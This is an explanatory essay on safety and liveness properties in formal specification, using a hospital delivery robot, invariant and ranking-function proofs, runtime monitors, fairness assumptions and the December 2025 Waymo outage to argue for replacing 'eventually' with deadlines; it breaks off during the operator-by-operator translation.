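# Safety and Liveness Properties in Specifying Autonomous Systems: Replacing "Eventually" with a Deadline

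## What safety and liveness properties are

Safety and liveness are the two basic kinds of requirement that computer scientists place on a system's behaviour over time. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a train waiting at a signal getting a green light. The distinction arose in the study of programs that run at the same time and share data. It is now used throughout the formal specification of autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots, which means writing their requirements in a mathematical language precise enough for a computer to check.

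"Eventually" sets no time limit, so a train that waits ten years for its green light has not violated the liveness property, provided the light does change. Engineers who write requirements for real machines therefore often replace "eventually" with a fixed time. Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who introduced the distinction between safety and liveness, already noted in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) that for real programs it is not enough to prove that something must eventually happen, since one wants it to happen "within some reasonable length of time".

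### Traces and temporal operators

A hospital robot carries medicines and samples between wards. It must never touch a person, and it must serve every delivery request. The hospital can state the second requirement as "eventually" or as "within 120 ticks", where a tick is one unit of the robot's clock.

A trace is the infinite sequence of states that one run of a system produces. A state of the robot might record where it is, whether it is touching someone, whether a ward has just made a request and whether the robot is handing over a parcel. Real robots get switched off, so some runs end. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the trace of such a run infinite by repeating its last state for ever. A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement, and a system has the property exactly when every trace it can produce belongs to that set.

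Writing such sets down takes a notation for time. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science for this purpose in 1977, and Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), used two of its operators. The formula $\Box p$, "always $p$", means that $p$ holds now and forever. The formula $\Diamond p$, "eventually $p$", means that $p$ holds now or at some time in the future. A further operator, "until", joins two conditions: $p \; \mathcal{U} \; q$ means that $q$ holds at some moment and that $p$ holds at every moment before it. The robot's two requirements become

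$$\Box \neg \mathit{touch} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \Diamond \mathit{deliver}).$$

The formula on the right is a response property: at every moment, if there is a request, a delivery follows sooner or later. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, list this pattern among the very common ones. One delivery answers every request still open, so a hospital that wants each ward served has to write the formula once per ward. Even that is enough only if no ward ever has two requests open at once.

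Some sensible requirements cannot be expressed in this notation. "It is always possible for the robot to reach the pharmacy" depends on the other traces the robot could have followed from each point, not just on the trace it did follow. Sogokon and colleagues note that expressing it requires a branching-time logic, which can quantify over possible futures. The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because a robot can meet it without ever going to the pharmacy.

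### From Lamport's distinction to exact definitions

In Lamport's original wording, a safety property states that "something will not happen" and a liveness property that "something must happen". The familiar words "bad" and "good" appear in the 1982 paper by Owicki and Lamport. Lamport started from partial correctness and termination, two notions for ordinary single-process programs. Partial correctness means that a program, given proper input, never stops with a wrong answer, and termination means that it does stop. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport recalls that few of the multiprocess algorithms he worked on were supposed to stop. He therefore generalised partial correctness to safety, which is what a program is allowed to do, and termination to liveness, which is what it must eventually do. Keeping the two separate was also justified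 because they required quite different methods of proof.

None of this was a definition yet. Lamport supplied one for safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness the year after. Let $S$ be the set of states, $S^*$ the set of finite sequences of states, $S^\omega$ the set of infinite ones, and $\sigma_i$ the first $i$ states of a trace $\sigma$. In Alpern and Schneider's formulation, $P$ is a safety property if

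$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega: \; \sigma \notin P \; \Rightarrow \; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta \in S^\omega: \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P.$$

In words, every trace that violates $P$ has a finite beginning such that any trace starting with it also violates $P$. Katoen (2019) calls such a beginning a bad prefix in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a university lecture on model checking. For the requirement that the robot never touches a person, a bad prefix is any finite run that includes a contact, because nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the contact.

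The last state of a bad prefix need not look bad on its own. In Katoen's example, a cash machine may pay out only after someone has entered a correct PIN. Paying out is normal for the machine, so one has to check the history to see that it was wrong. Similarly, a robot may open its medicine drawer only after a nurse has scanned a badge. If the state includes a variable that records whether the scan has taken place, the requirement becomes a condition on single states. Lamport points out that this method works for every safety property.

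For liveness the definition is shorter. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^* \;\; \exists \beta \in S^\omega: \; \alpha\beta \in P,$$

so that every finite run, however badly it has gone, has some continuation that satisfies $P$. The robot may have forty requests open and a flat battery. It is still possible to write down a future in which someone charges it and it makes all forty deliveries, and therefore "every request is eventually served" is a liveness property. Note that $\beta$ ranges over all sequences of states and not only over those that this particular robot can produce. The classification belongs to the requirement, and it stays the same when the hospital buys a different robot.

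Alpern and Schneider defended this definition against both wider and narrower ones. If a property fails their test, some finite run has no satisfying continuation. That is what it means for "a bad thing" to have happened, so the property is at least partly a safety property, and a wider definition of liveness would wrongly include it. They also rejected narrower definitions. One of these, absolute liveness, requires that adding any finite run before a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. The robot's response property doesn't meet this requirement, because a trace with no requests satisfies the property, but the same trace placed after an unanswered request does not. Absolute liveness is therefore too narrow, since it excludes guaranteed service, which is about the most typical liveness requirement there is.

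The bad thing in a safety property always happens at an identifiable point, but the good thing in a liveness property need not, because it may consist of infinitely many events, as when a process must make progress again and again forever. Alpern and Schneider conceded that no proof could show a definition like theirs to be correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. They thought the definition was supported by a theorem linking the two classes and by the fact that both are familiar objects in topology (safety properties are closed sets and liveness properties are dense sets).

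### Every property is a safety part and a liveness part

Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved this theorem using topology. The proof below follows *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) and requires only the idea of a closure.

The closure of a property $P$, written $\mathrm{cl}(P)$, is the set of traces whose finite beginnings can each be extended to a trace in $P$. It contains every trace in $P$ and may contain others.

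1. The closure is a safety property. If a trace lies outside $\mathrm{cl}(P)$, then it has a finite beginning that no trace in $P$ shares. Every other trace with this beginning lies outside $\mathrm{cl}(P)$ for the same reason, so the beginning is a bad prefix.
2. Let $L$ contain the traces in $P$ together with all traces outside $\mathrm{cl}(P)$. Then $L$ is a liveness property. Take any finite run $\alpha$. If some continuation puts it in $P$, that continuation also puts it in $L$. If none does, then every trace that begins with $\alpha$ lies outside $\mathrm{cl}(P)$, and so in $L$. Either way $\alpha$ has a continuation in $L$.
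3. The intersection of $\mathrm{cl}(P)$ and $L$ is $P$. A trace in $P$ belongs to both. Conversely, a trace in $L$ is either in $P$ or outside $\mathrm{cl}(P)$, and if it is also in $\mathrm{cl}(P)$, only the first possibility remains.

The recipe applies to the requirement "the robot keeps clear of people until it delivers, and it does deliver", or $\mathit{clear} \; \mathcal{U} \; \mathit{deliver}$. This is not a safety property, because a robot that keeps clear for ever and never delivers violates it, yet every finite part of that run can be extended to a run that satisfies it. It is not a liveness property either, because once a robot comes too close to someone before delivering, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement. The closure consists of the satisfying traces and those in which the robot keeps clear for ever without delivering. The safety part is therefore "the robot keeps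 clear as long as it has not delivered", and the liveness part can be "the robot eventually delivers".

The set $L$ from the proof is slightly larger than that, because it also contains the traces in which the robot first comes too close to someone and then never delivers. Including them is harmless, since the safety part already excludes them. Katoen states the general rule that, among all possible splits, the closure is the strongest safety part and $L$ is the weakest liveness part.

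Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Liveness requirements can therefore combine to impose a safety property. Consider "the robot never touches a person, or it ends up parked in bay A for ever" and the same sentence with bay B. Each is a liveness property, because any finite run can continue with the robot parked in the right bay for good. But no robot can end up in both bays, so together they amount to "the robot never touches a person", which is a safety property. Gordon Plotkin, whose topological suggestion Alpern and Schneider had used, disliked their definition for this reason. Dederichs and Weber later also found arbitrary liveness properties troublesome. *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View*, a 1991 reply, grants the observation but locates the trouble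 in "the nature of liveness, not in its definition", which seems right. In practice, a specifier who wants to know what a set of liveness requirements forbids has to examine them together.

### Cases that test the definitions

Observation can establish that some liveness properties hold but not others, although the informal slogans suggest that it never can. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) provides helpful terms for this distinction. A property is always finitely refutable if every violation shows in a finite part of the trace (the definition of safety), sometimes finitely refutable if some violations do, and never finitely refutable if none do (liveness). The same three grades exist for confirmation. Applied to the robot, they give the following.

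| Requirement | Class | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never touches a person | safety | always | never |
| The robot eventually delivers this parcel | liveness | never | always |
| Every request is eventually served | liveness | never | never |
| The robot keeps clear until it delivers, and it delivers | neither | sometimes | always |
| From some moment on, the robot stays parked | liveness | never | never |

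"Eventually delivers this parcel" is a liveness property that a finite run can confirm, because it is fulfilled once the parcel arrives. Properties that a finite run can always confirm when they hold are called co-safety or guarantee properties, and they are exactly the complements of safety properties. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives "eventually $s$ is reached" as its standard example. Co-safety and liveness overlap but are not the same, as *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) notes. In the table, the "until" requirement is co-safety but not liveness, and the response property is the reverse.

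The response property is the most common form of progress requirement. No finite record of the robot's work, however long, can confirm or refute it. Even if the robot has served every request so far, a new one may arrive and wait forever. A request that has been open for a year may still be served tomorrow. If the property instead sets a limit of 120 ticks, the 121st tick without a delivery refutes it.

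Other properties are easy to misclassify because of their names or subject matter. Owicki and Lamport count freedom from deadlock as a safety property because it only forbids the system to enter a state in which no further step is possible, even though its name suggests a requirement to make progress. First come, first served is also a safety property. It forbids serving a request ahead of an earlier one, and a robot that serves nobody never does that. Lamport originally classified partial correctness as safety and termination as liveness, and both classifications hold. Partial correctness is a safety property because if a robot's route planner stops with a route through a locked door, the error is visible as soon as it stops. Termination is a liveness property because a planner that is still running may yet stop. Together, the two properties are called total correctness.

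Only the set of all traces is both a safety property and a liveness property, and as a requirement it rules nothing out. A requirement that no trace satisfies is also a safety property, and its bad prefix is the empty run. These odd cases show that the definitions classify requirements only by how they can be violated.

### Fairness assumptions

Hardly any model of a robot satisfies "every request is eventually served" without further assumptions. The model describes which steps are possible, and it usually permits a trace in which the robot could move but never does. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018), a survey by van Glabbeek and Höfner, states that no interesting liveness property holds without at least the assumption of progress, which means roughly that a system does not stop while it can still take a step.

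Progress alone is often not enough. The robot may be busy forever with requests from the surgical ward while one from paediatrics waits. A fairness assumption excludes such traces by requiring that a step is eventually taken if it stays possible (weak fairness) or keeps becoming possible (strong fairness). Suppose the robot needs a lift. Under weak fairness, the robot eventually boards if the lift stays free from some moment on. If other people keep using the lift, so that it is free again and again but never for good, only strong fairness guarantees that the robot boards. Lamport's 1977 paper already used a fairness assumption, restricting its liveness proofs to "legitimate" executions, in which every process that has not halted takes infinitely many steps.

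Safety properties do not need fairness assumptions. Owicki and Lamport note that any safety property that holds under fair scheduling also holds under unfair scheduling. Fairness constrains only a run's infinite behavior, which matters for liveness properties, whereas every safety violation occurs within a finite bad prefix. If the system touches a person at tick 50 of an unfair run, some fair run has the same first 50 ticks and therefore contains the same violation.

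Researchers disagree about how much fairness to assume. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) gives the example of Alice, who picks one of two breakfasts each day. Both weak and strong fairness require her to have each kind eventually, although a real Alice could choose jam every morning of her life. In their survey, van Glabbeek and Höfner object that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair in this sense. They recommend a weaker assumption called justness, which says roughly that activity in unrelated parts of a system cannot hold up a component forever. Real implementations almost always meet it. The objection carries weight for the hospital. A proof that the robot serves every request under strong fairness applies only to a building whose lift meets that assumption, and somebody has to check that the hospital's lift does. The assumption also sets no time limit, so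 it allows a wait of a minute or a century.

### Two senses of "safety"

Safety means freedom from harm in everyday speech and in most of engineering, but the formal term does not refer to harm. "The robot never plays the wrong chime on arrival" is a safety property even though a wrong chime hurts nobody, while a patient's life may depend on the liveness property "After a power cut the ventilator eventually restarts." The names are partly an accident, because Lamport took both from the theory of Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where they had narrower and rather different meanings.

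The two senses of "safety" conflict in documents where both matter. Sogokon and colleagues warn that a "safety specification" in industry may well include liveness requirements, such as reaching a target state eventually, along with strict deadlines and the absence of oscillations. Writers on artificial intelligence also use the broad sense. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative guarantees that they satisfy a "safety specification". They explain in a footnote that they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not safety in the strict sense of formal methods. Such a specification can contain a liveness property, and proving that a system satisfies it then requires fairness assumptions or a deadline.

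## Why specifiers prefer safety properties, and what safety alone leaves out

Specifiers usually state a requirement as a safety property when they can. Their reasons involve testing, proof, the simplified models that proofs rely on, and what people want when they are waiting for an answer. All of these reasons are open to objections. A specification with only safety properties also has a serious gap, because a hospital robot that never leaves its charging station can satisfy it.

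### What a monitor can report

Tests and log files cover only a finite part of a system's run. Testers can therefore catch violations of safety properties, which always show up in a finite part of the run, but not violations of liveness properties, however long they watch.

A monitor is a program that watches a run and reports when the run violates or fulfils a requirement. Write $u$ for the run so far and $P$ for the property. The monitor has three possible verdicts:

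$$\text{verdict}(u) = \begin{cases} \text{violated} & \text{if } u\beta \notin P \text{ for every } \beta \in S^\omega \\ \text{fulfilled} & \text{if } u\beta \in P \text{ for every } \beta \in S^\omega \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The three cases correspond to what Kupferman calls bad, good and undetermined prefixes in *Variations on Safety*. "Violated" and "fulfilled" are final because every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, and likewise for good prefixes.

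Suppose ward A requests a parcel at tick 0 and receives it at tick 90. Ward B requests one at tick 200. The robot brushes against a visitor at tick 340, and ward B is still waiting at tick 350.

| Requirement | Tick 50 | Tick 100 | Tick 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never touches a person | undecided | undecided | violated |
| Ward A's parcel eventually arrives | undecided | fulfilled | fulfilled |
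| Every request is eventually served | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Every request is served within 120 ticks | undecided | undecided | violated |

No finite run can confirm or refute the response property in the third row. A hospital monitor for this property would therefore report "undecided" for as long as it ran, whatever the robot did.

A time limit makes the monitor useful and keeps its memory small. Kupferman notes that one can often put a fixed time limit on an eventuality, and that a monitor can then check the resulting property by looking at stretches of a fixed length. For the robot, every stretch of 121 consecutive states that begins with a request must contain a delivery. The monitor has to keep only the last 121 states, and if the hospital checks several such requirements, their monitors can share one record.

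However, a monitor that has detected no violation provides only weak evidence that a robot is safe. No finite run can confirm the property "never touches a person", so the verdict is the same for a careful robot as for a reckless one that has been lucky so far. The monitor also reports a contact only after it has happened. Preventing contact requires a shield, a component that overrides an unsafe action before the robot takes it.

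A property can also be refuted by inference rather than observation. Lamport points out in *Liveness*, a session of an online tutorial, that someone who knows which algorithm produced a run may be able to infer that it will never reach its goal. In a model with finitely many states, the evidence is a run that returns to an earlier state and can then repeat the same loop forever. Hillel Wayne calls this a "lasso" in an essay also called *Safety and Liveness Properties*. A crash also counts, as a loop with one state.

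Lassos can refute liveness properties of models, but they are less useful for a machine in service. A robot that returns to the same recorded state may act differently the next time, because the record omits the visitors, the state of the floor and the wear on the wheels. Once the robot is working in the hospital, anyone watching it can observe violations only of safety properties, or of the safety part of other properties.

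### Proof by invariant and proof by ranking function

Unlike testing, a proof covers every run of the system. The standard proof of a safety property uses an invariant, a condition on single states that holds in every state the system can reach. It is enough to check that the condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. Requirements about the history of a run also fit this pattern if the state includes a variable like the one that records the badge scan.

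As Wayne notes, liveness properties have no equivalent of invariants, because they always concern entire traces. A liveness proof has to show that the system gets closer to its goal and does not stop on the way. Such proofs usually use a ranking function, which gives each state a natural number that falls with every step towards the goal, and fairness assumptions, which ensure that the system takes those steps.

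A small model of the robot allows one proof of each kind. The robot is in a straight corridor, $n$ cells from a ward, and a person may be in the cell directly ahead. A lamp on the robot warns people that the robot is about to move. At the start, the lamp is off and the robot has touched nobody. Four kinds of step are possible.

- **Scan.** If $n > 0$, the lamp is off and the cell ahead is empty, the robot switches the lamp on.
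- **Advance.** If the lamp is on, the robot moves one cell and switches the lamp off, so that $n$ falls by 1. If a person is in that cell, the robot touches them and shuts down for good.
- **Enter.** If the lamp is off, a person may step into the cell ahead.
- **Leave.** A person in the cell ahead steps out of it.

The safety property is that the robot never touches anyone. "No contact so far" is the obvious candidate for an invariant, but the proof fails with it. Take a state with no contact so far, in which the lamp is on and a person is in the cell ahead. The condition holds there, and an Advance breaks it. The robot can never actually get into this state, but the condition doesn't exclude it. The remedy is a stronger condition:

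$$\text{no contact so far, and never both } \mathit{lamp} \text{ and } \mathit{person\ ahead}.$$

The condition holds at the start. Scan switches the lamp on only when the cell is empty. Advance happens only when the lamp is on, so by the condition the cell is empty and no contact occurs. The lamp is off afterwards. Enter requires the lamp to be off, and Leave empties the cell. All four steps therefore preserve the condition, which completes the proof.

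The liveness property is that the robot eventually reaches the ward. Let $\ell$ be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and take as ranking function

$$r = 2n - \ell.$$

Scan and Advance each lower $r$ by 1, with Advance taking it from $2n - 1$ to $2(n-1)$. Enter and Leave do not change it. Because $r$ cannot fall below zero, the robot is at the ward after $2n$ of its own steps. Proving that the robot takes those steps requires three assumptions. First, a robot with its lamp on must eventually advance. Weak fairness is enough for this because the step stays possible until the robot takes it. Second, a person in the cell ahead must eventually leave. Third, Scan needs strong fairness, as boarding the busy lift did, because visitors can repeatedly fill and empty the cell.

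The liveness proof also requires the invariant, so at least some of the safety work has to come first. After a contact, the robot would shut down, and a lit lamp would no longer lead to further progress. Lamport, in *Temporal Logic*, gives the rule for using an invariant in a liveness proof. If $I$ is an invariant, then to show that $P$ always leads to $Q$, it is enough to show that $I \wedge P$ always leads to $Q$.

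The safety proof also relies on the assumption that nobody steps in front of a lit lamp. This assumption is itself a safety property, so a corridor camera can catch someone breaking it. No camera could ever refute the liveness proof's assumption that every visitor eventually moves on. The hospital can therefore test only the safety proof's assumption about visitors, and this difference seems to matter more than the extra lines of proof.

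Invariants can be hard to find. The obvious candidate failed even for a robot in a straight corridor, and larger systems may need their invariants strengthened many times. A liveness proof takes additional work, but it can show which assumptions a system depends on. Lamport gives the example of several processes that share a semaphore, a variable that lets one process at a time into a critical section. An automatic checker confirms that two processes are never inside together and that, whenever a process is waiting, some process gets in. Under weak fairness, it also finds a run in which one process waits forever while others go in and out. Strong fairness rules out that run. Lamport concludes that an implementer should know when an algorithm depends on strong fairness. Likewise, the hospital learns from its proof that the robot's deliveries depend on visitors letting it through.

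### Coarser models and separate components

Few real systems are small enough to verify in full detail, so verifiers replace them with a coarser model that merges many states into one. The coarser model keeps every trace of the original and usually adds more. If all its traces satisfy a safety or liveness property, the original satisfies it too. The added traces affect the two kinds of property differently.

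Suppose the verifier merges all positions in the corridor into "under way" but keeps "arrived" as a separate value, and still tracks the lamp, the person ahead and any contact. An Advance from "under way" now leads either to "arrived" or back to "under way", since the model no longer records which cell the robot is in. In one trace of this model, the robot scans and advances for ever without reaching the ward, which no real robot can do in a finite corridor. This false loop violates the liveness property, so the liveness proof fails even though the real robot always arrives. The safety proof still succeeds because its invariant does not mention the robot's position.

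A fairness assumption would remove the loop. The verifier could assume that the robot eventually takes the step from "under way" to "arrived" if that step keeps being possible. In the coarse model, that step is possible on every Advance, but in the real corridor it is possible only from the last cell. To justify the assumption, the verifier has to show that the robot reaches the last cell, which again requires the ranking function.

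Coarse models also cause false alarms about safety. If the verifier had left out the lamp, the model would contain runs in which the robot drives into someone, and the safety proof would fail. Such an alarm is easier to deal with because it consists of a finite run, which the verifier can replay in the detailed model to find the step that is impossible there. Replaying the false loop is less conclusive. With ten cells to go, the robot can advance nine times and still be under way, so the first nine rounds of the loop succeed without indicating that the tenth will fail.

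Safety properties also make it easier to verify components one at a time. Suppose two robots, A and B, pass parcels to each other, and all parcels arrive at the hospital with labels. Each robot guarantees that it never hands over an unlabelled parcel as long as it has never received one. Each guarantee depends on the other, but together they imply that neither robot ever hands over an unlabelled parcel. The first robot to do so would have broken its own guarantee, because it could not have received an unlabelled parcel before then.

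The same reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose robot A guarantees that it will eventually send B a parcel if B eventually sends one to A, and robot B guarantees the reverse. If both robots stand still forever, they keep their guarantees, because neither condition is ever met. The argument that worked for labels starts from a first violation, but there is no first violation here.

This circle matters in practice when robots communicate. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wiltsche, 2018), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, describes robots that have to keep their part of a protocol only if their partner keeps its own. With a naive formalisation, if no robot keeps its guarantees at the outset, all of them may do anything. Wiltsche avoids this by restricting the form of the specifications for communication. In the parcel example, it is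 enough for A to promise the first parcel unconditionally. Liveness can therefore be proved component by component, but somebody has to find the circle and decide where to break it.

### How much "eventually" is worth

The arguments so far are about convenience, and a determined verifier could accept the extra work. Butler Lampson, a designer of computer systems, argues in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2021) that the result of that work has little value. He holds that safety is usually what matters, because "eventually" is "not very useful". People want a result within two seconds, and that is a safety property because the system has violated it once two seconds pass without a result.

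The argument for preferring safety properties has three premises: an answer is useful only if it comes in time, "eventually" permits any delay, and a requirement with a time limit is a safety property. If all three hold, the liveness property is too weak to express what the user wants, and the requirement that does express it is a safety property. The first premise generalises about users, and is plausible for a hospital ward waiting for a blood sample. The third depends on unstated assumptions about clocks.

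Lamport has acknowledged that a liveness property cannot require a response even within a hundred years. In Lamport's experience, most of the benefit of writing a specification comes from its safety part, and the liveness part typically makes up less than five percent of the text. Lamport advised writing the liveness part anyway, since it is usually easy, but spending most of the effort on the safety part when looking for errors.

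Lamport also defends liveness properties as a simplification that deliberately leaves out speed. The tutorial addresses the complaint that knowing a program terminates is useless if it might run for a billion years. One can model time and prove a limit, but Lamport thinks this is not worth the effort in most applications. A liveness property is a compromise between checking only what the system must not do and working out how long everything takes. Timeouts, for instance, can almost always be modelled as events that may happen at any moment, because their exact timing generally affects performance and not correctness.

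A failed liveness proof can be more informative than a successful one. A robot that always delivers within some fixed time also delivers eventually, so a robot that might never deliver can't guarantee any deadline. As Lamport puts it, an algorithm that never terminates is not going to terminate in a billion years. A designer who finds an endless loop in the robot's route planner therefore doesn't have to ask whether the limit should have been 120 ticks or 1,200.

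The strength of this defence depends on the system. Someone who writes a sorting algorithm does not know what computer it will run on, so it makes sense to prove that it finishes and to measure its speed separately. The hospital knows its robot, its corridors and how long a sample keeps, so it can set a deadline. Wiltsche's rescue controllers are a harder case. The thesis shows that they are guaranteed to find and rescue their targets, and states that efficiency in time was not the main motivation. That guarantee excludes a search that goes round in circles for ever, but not one that takes a week, during which someone trapped under a collapsed building could die.

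People who write "eventually" often have a time limit in mind. Wayne calls these limits "implicit timescales" and gives the example of a message about brunch that arrives ten days late. Wayne suggests counting an event that comes far too late as a violation of liveness, like one that never comes. This is sensible in conversation, but proving a formula that uses "eventually" rules out only the case where the event never comes.

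Lampson also brings the two positions closer by remarking that a liveness proof often works by counting steps, loop iterations or function calls, and so contains a proof of a time bound. For example, the ranking function $r$ for the corridor is 20 when there are ten cells to go and the lamp is off, so the robot arrives after exactly ten scans and ten advances. The proof does not give the number of ticks, since visitors may block the corridor for any length of time between two of the robot's steps, and fairness puts no limit on that. If the hospital could guarantee that nobody stands in the way for longer than some fixed time, most of the proof of a deadline would already be done.

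### A robot that does nothing

Code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification, as Lampson notes. Lamport makes the same point about mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes are never in the critical section together. An algorithm satisfies this trivially if no process ever enters. The hospital's requirement that its robot never touch a person has the same weakness, because a robot that cannot move would satisfy it.

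If a system can meet a safety requirement from a given starting state, it can meet it by staying in that state forever. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) uses a definition of safety that covers only properties that do not depend on how often a state is repeated. Under this definition, a trace satisfies a safety property exactly when each of its finite beginnings, continued by repeating the last state forever, also satisfies it. The shortest such beginning is the first state alone, so if a trace satisfies the property, repeating its first state forever does too.

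This seems to contradict Lampson's other claim, that "within two seconds" is a safety property, since a system that does nothing fails to answer within two seconds. Lampson resolves the conflict by pointing out that a specification with real time also includes a clock, and that the requirement that the clock keep ticking is a liveness property. If every part of the state stands still, the clock does too, and no deadline passes. A deadline therefore rules out the idle robot only because the clock is required to keep ticking.

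The do-nothing solution matters little when people write programs by hand, because no programmer would submit it, but it matters more in synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification. Wiltsche describes rescue robots whose controllers an algorithm derives from temporal formulas, one of which requires a robot to visit each location in the search area repeatedly. Wiltsche warns that sequences consisting only of the initial state can satisfy a specification that contains no liveness formula. The synthesis algorithm looks for the simplest controller that satisfies the formulas, and in this case that controller may block, which means that it reaches a point from which it cannot continue. Since the controller still satisfies the specification, the fault lies in the specification, and Wiltsche considers it very difficult to verify that a specification in temporal logic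 is complete.

The obvious repair is to add a progress requirement, but a carelessly worded one can forbid steps that the safety part allows. Suppose the safety part allows the robot to enter the laundry, whose door opens only from outside, so the robot can't leave. Suppose the liveness part requires every request to be served eventually. Together they forbid the robot to enter the laundry while a request is open, although no rule about its movements does. Lamport calls a pair of requirements machine closed if every finite run that satisfies the safety part can be extended to satisfy both parts. The laundry pair isn't machine closed. Lamport warns that such specifications are hard to understand, because readers can't tell from the list of permitted steps whether the system may take a given step. Specifiers usually avoid this problem by expressing progress as fairness for steps that the safety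 part already allows.

### Stopped cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power failure that hit about a third of San Francisco. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped before crossing and others stopped in the middle of the junction, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

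According to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but may ask human staff for a confirmation check "to ensure it makes the safest choice". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some answers came late. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 dispatchers were available at any one time for its entire fleet. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* adds that most cars pulled over and parked, and that there were 63 reported cases of cars stopping in junctions to wait for human commands. It also mentions that the cars lost their mobile connection, so the backlog may not have been the only cause.

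None of these reports describes how Waymo specifies its software, so we can't conclude from them that a progress requirement was missing. They do show what can happen when a vehicle's cautious option is to wait for an event that is slow to come. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who called for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Such a backup would make the assumption on which the cars' progress depends more reliable.

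Standing still also caused harm. At 5:46 that evening the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. The formal argument about doing nothing assumes that the entire state stays the same, including everything around the system, but when a car stops, a fire truck can still approach from behind. "Never block an emergency vehicle" is also a safety property, and a stationary car can violate it, so the formal result gives no reason to treat stopping as a safe default on a public road.

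Some of the taxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS observes that clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. The two robots that wait for each other's parcels have a similar problem.

The response property "every request for confirmation eventually gets an answer" quite possibly held for most of the cars that evening, since Waymo mentioned delays in its statement but no unanswered requests. The streets still jammed, because a car that waits twenty minutes for an answer stands in the junction all that time. A monitor for the response property would have reported "undecided" throughout, but a monitor with a limit of, say, two minutes could have raised the alarm while the first cars were waiting.

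## How a deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property

Replacing "eventually" with a time limit is mechanical. Each temporal operator has a version with a time limit, and any violation of that version can be shown with a finite run. This argument assumes that the clock reaches the deadline, but a mathematical model of a machine can contain runs in which it never does.

### The translation, operator by operator

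Suppose for now that a trace has exactly one state per tick. The formula $\Diamond_{\le k}\,p$ means that $p$ holds now or at one of the next $k$ ticks, and $\Box_{\ge k}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every tick from the $k$-th on. The formula $p \; \mathcal{U}_{\le k} \; q$ means that $q$ holds now or at one of the next $k$ ticks, and that $p$ holds at every tick before then.

| Requirement, and its version with a limit | Without a limit | With a limit | Where a bad prefix ends |
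|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ eventually; $p$ within $k$ ticks | $\Diamond p$ | $\Diamond_{\le k}\,p$ | at tick $k$, if $p$ has not held by then |
| every $p$ is eventually answered by $q$; every $p$ is answered within $k$ ticks | $\Box(p \rightarrow \Diamond q)$ | $\Box(p \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le k}\,q)$ | at tick $t+k$, if $p$ held at tick $t$ and $q$ at none of the ticks from $t$ to $t+k$ |
| $p$ infinitely often; $p$ in every window of $k$ ticks | $\Box\Diamond p$ | $\Box\Diamond_{\le k-1}\,p$ | at the last of $k$ successive ticks without $p$ |
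| eventually always $p$; $p$ from tick $k$ on | $\Diamond\Box p$ | $\Box_{\ge k}\,p$ | at any tick from $k$ on at which $p$ is false |
| $p$ until $q$; $p$ until $q$, and $q$ within $k$ ticks | $p \; \mathcal{U} \; q$ | $p \; \mathcal{U}_{\le k} \; q$ | at tick $k$, if $q$ has not held by then, or at any tick where $p$ is false and $q$ has not held yet |

Every trace that violates a requirement with a limit contains the finite run in the last column. To prove that the requirement is a safety property, we must show that no continuation of that run satisfies it.

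In the first row, a parcel must arrive within 120 ticks. If it has not arrived at any tick from 0 to 120, those 121 states are a bad prefix, because every continuation begins at tick 121 and any delivery in it comes too late. For the response property, the same argument starts at the tick of the request. If the robot must report its battery level in every window of 600 ticks, then 600 consecutive ticks without a report violate the requirement, because later reports don't fill the gap. If the robot must be parked from tick 28,800 on, being outside the bay at tick 30,000 alone violates the requirement.

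The limit gives the "until" requirement a new bad prefix, in which the robot keeps clear for 121 states without delivering.

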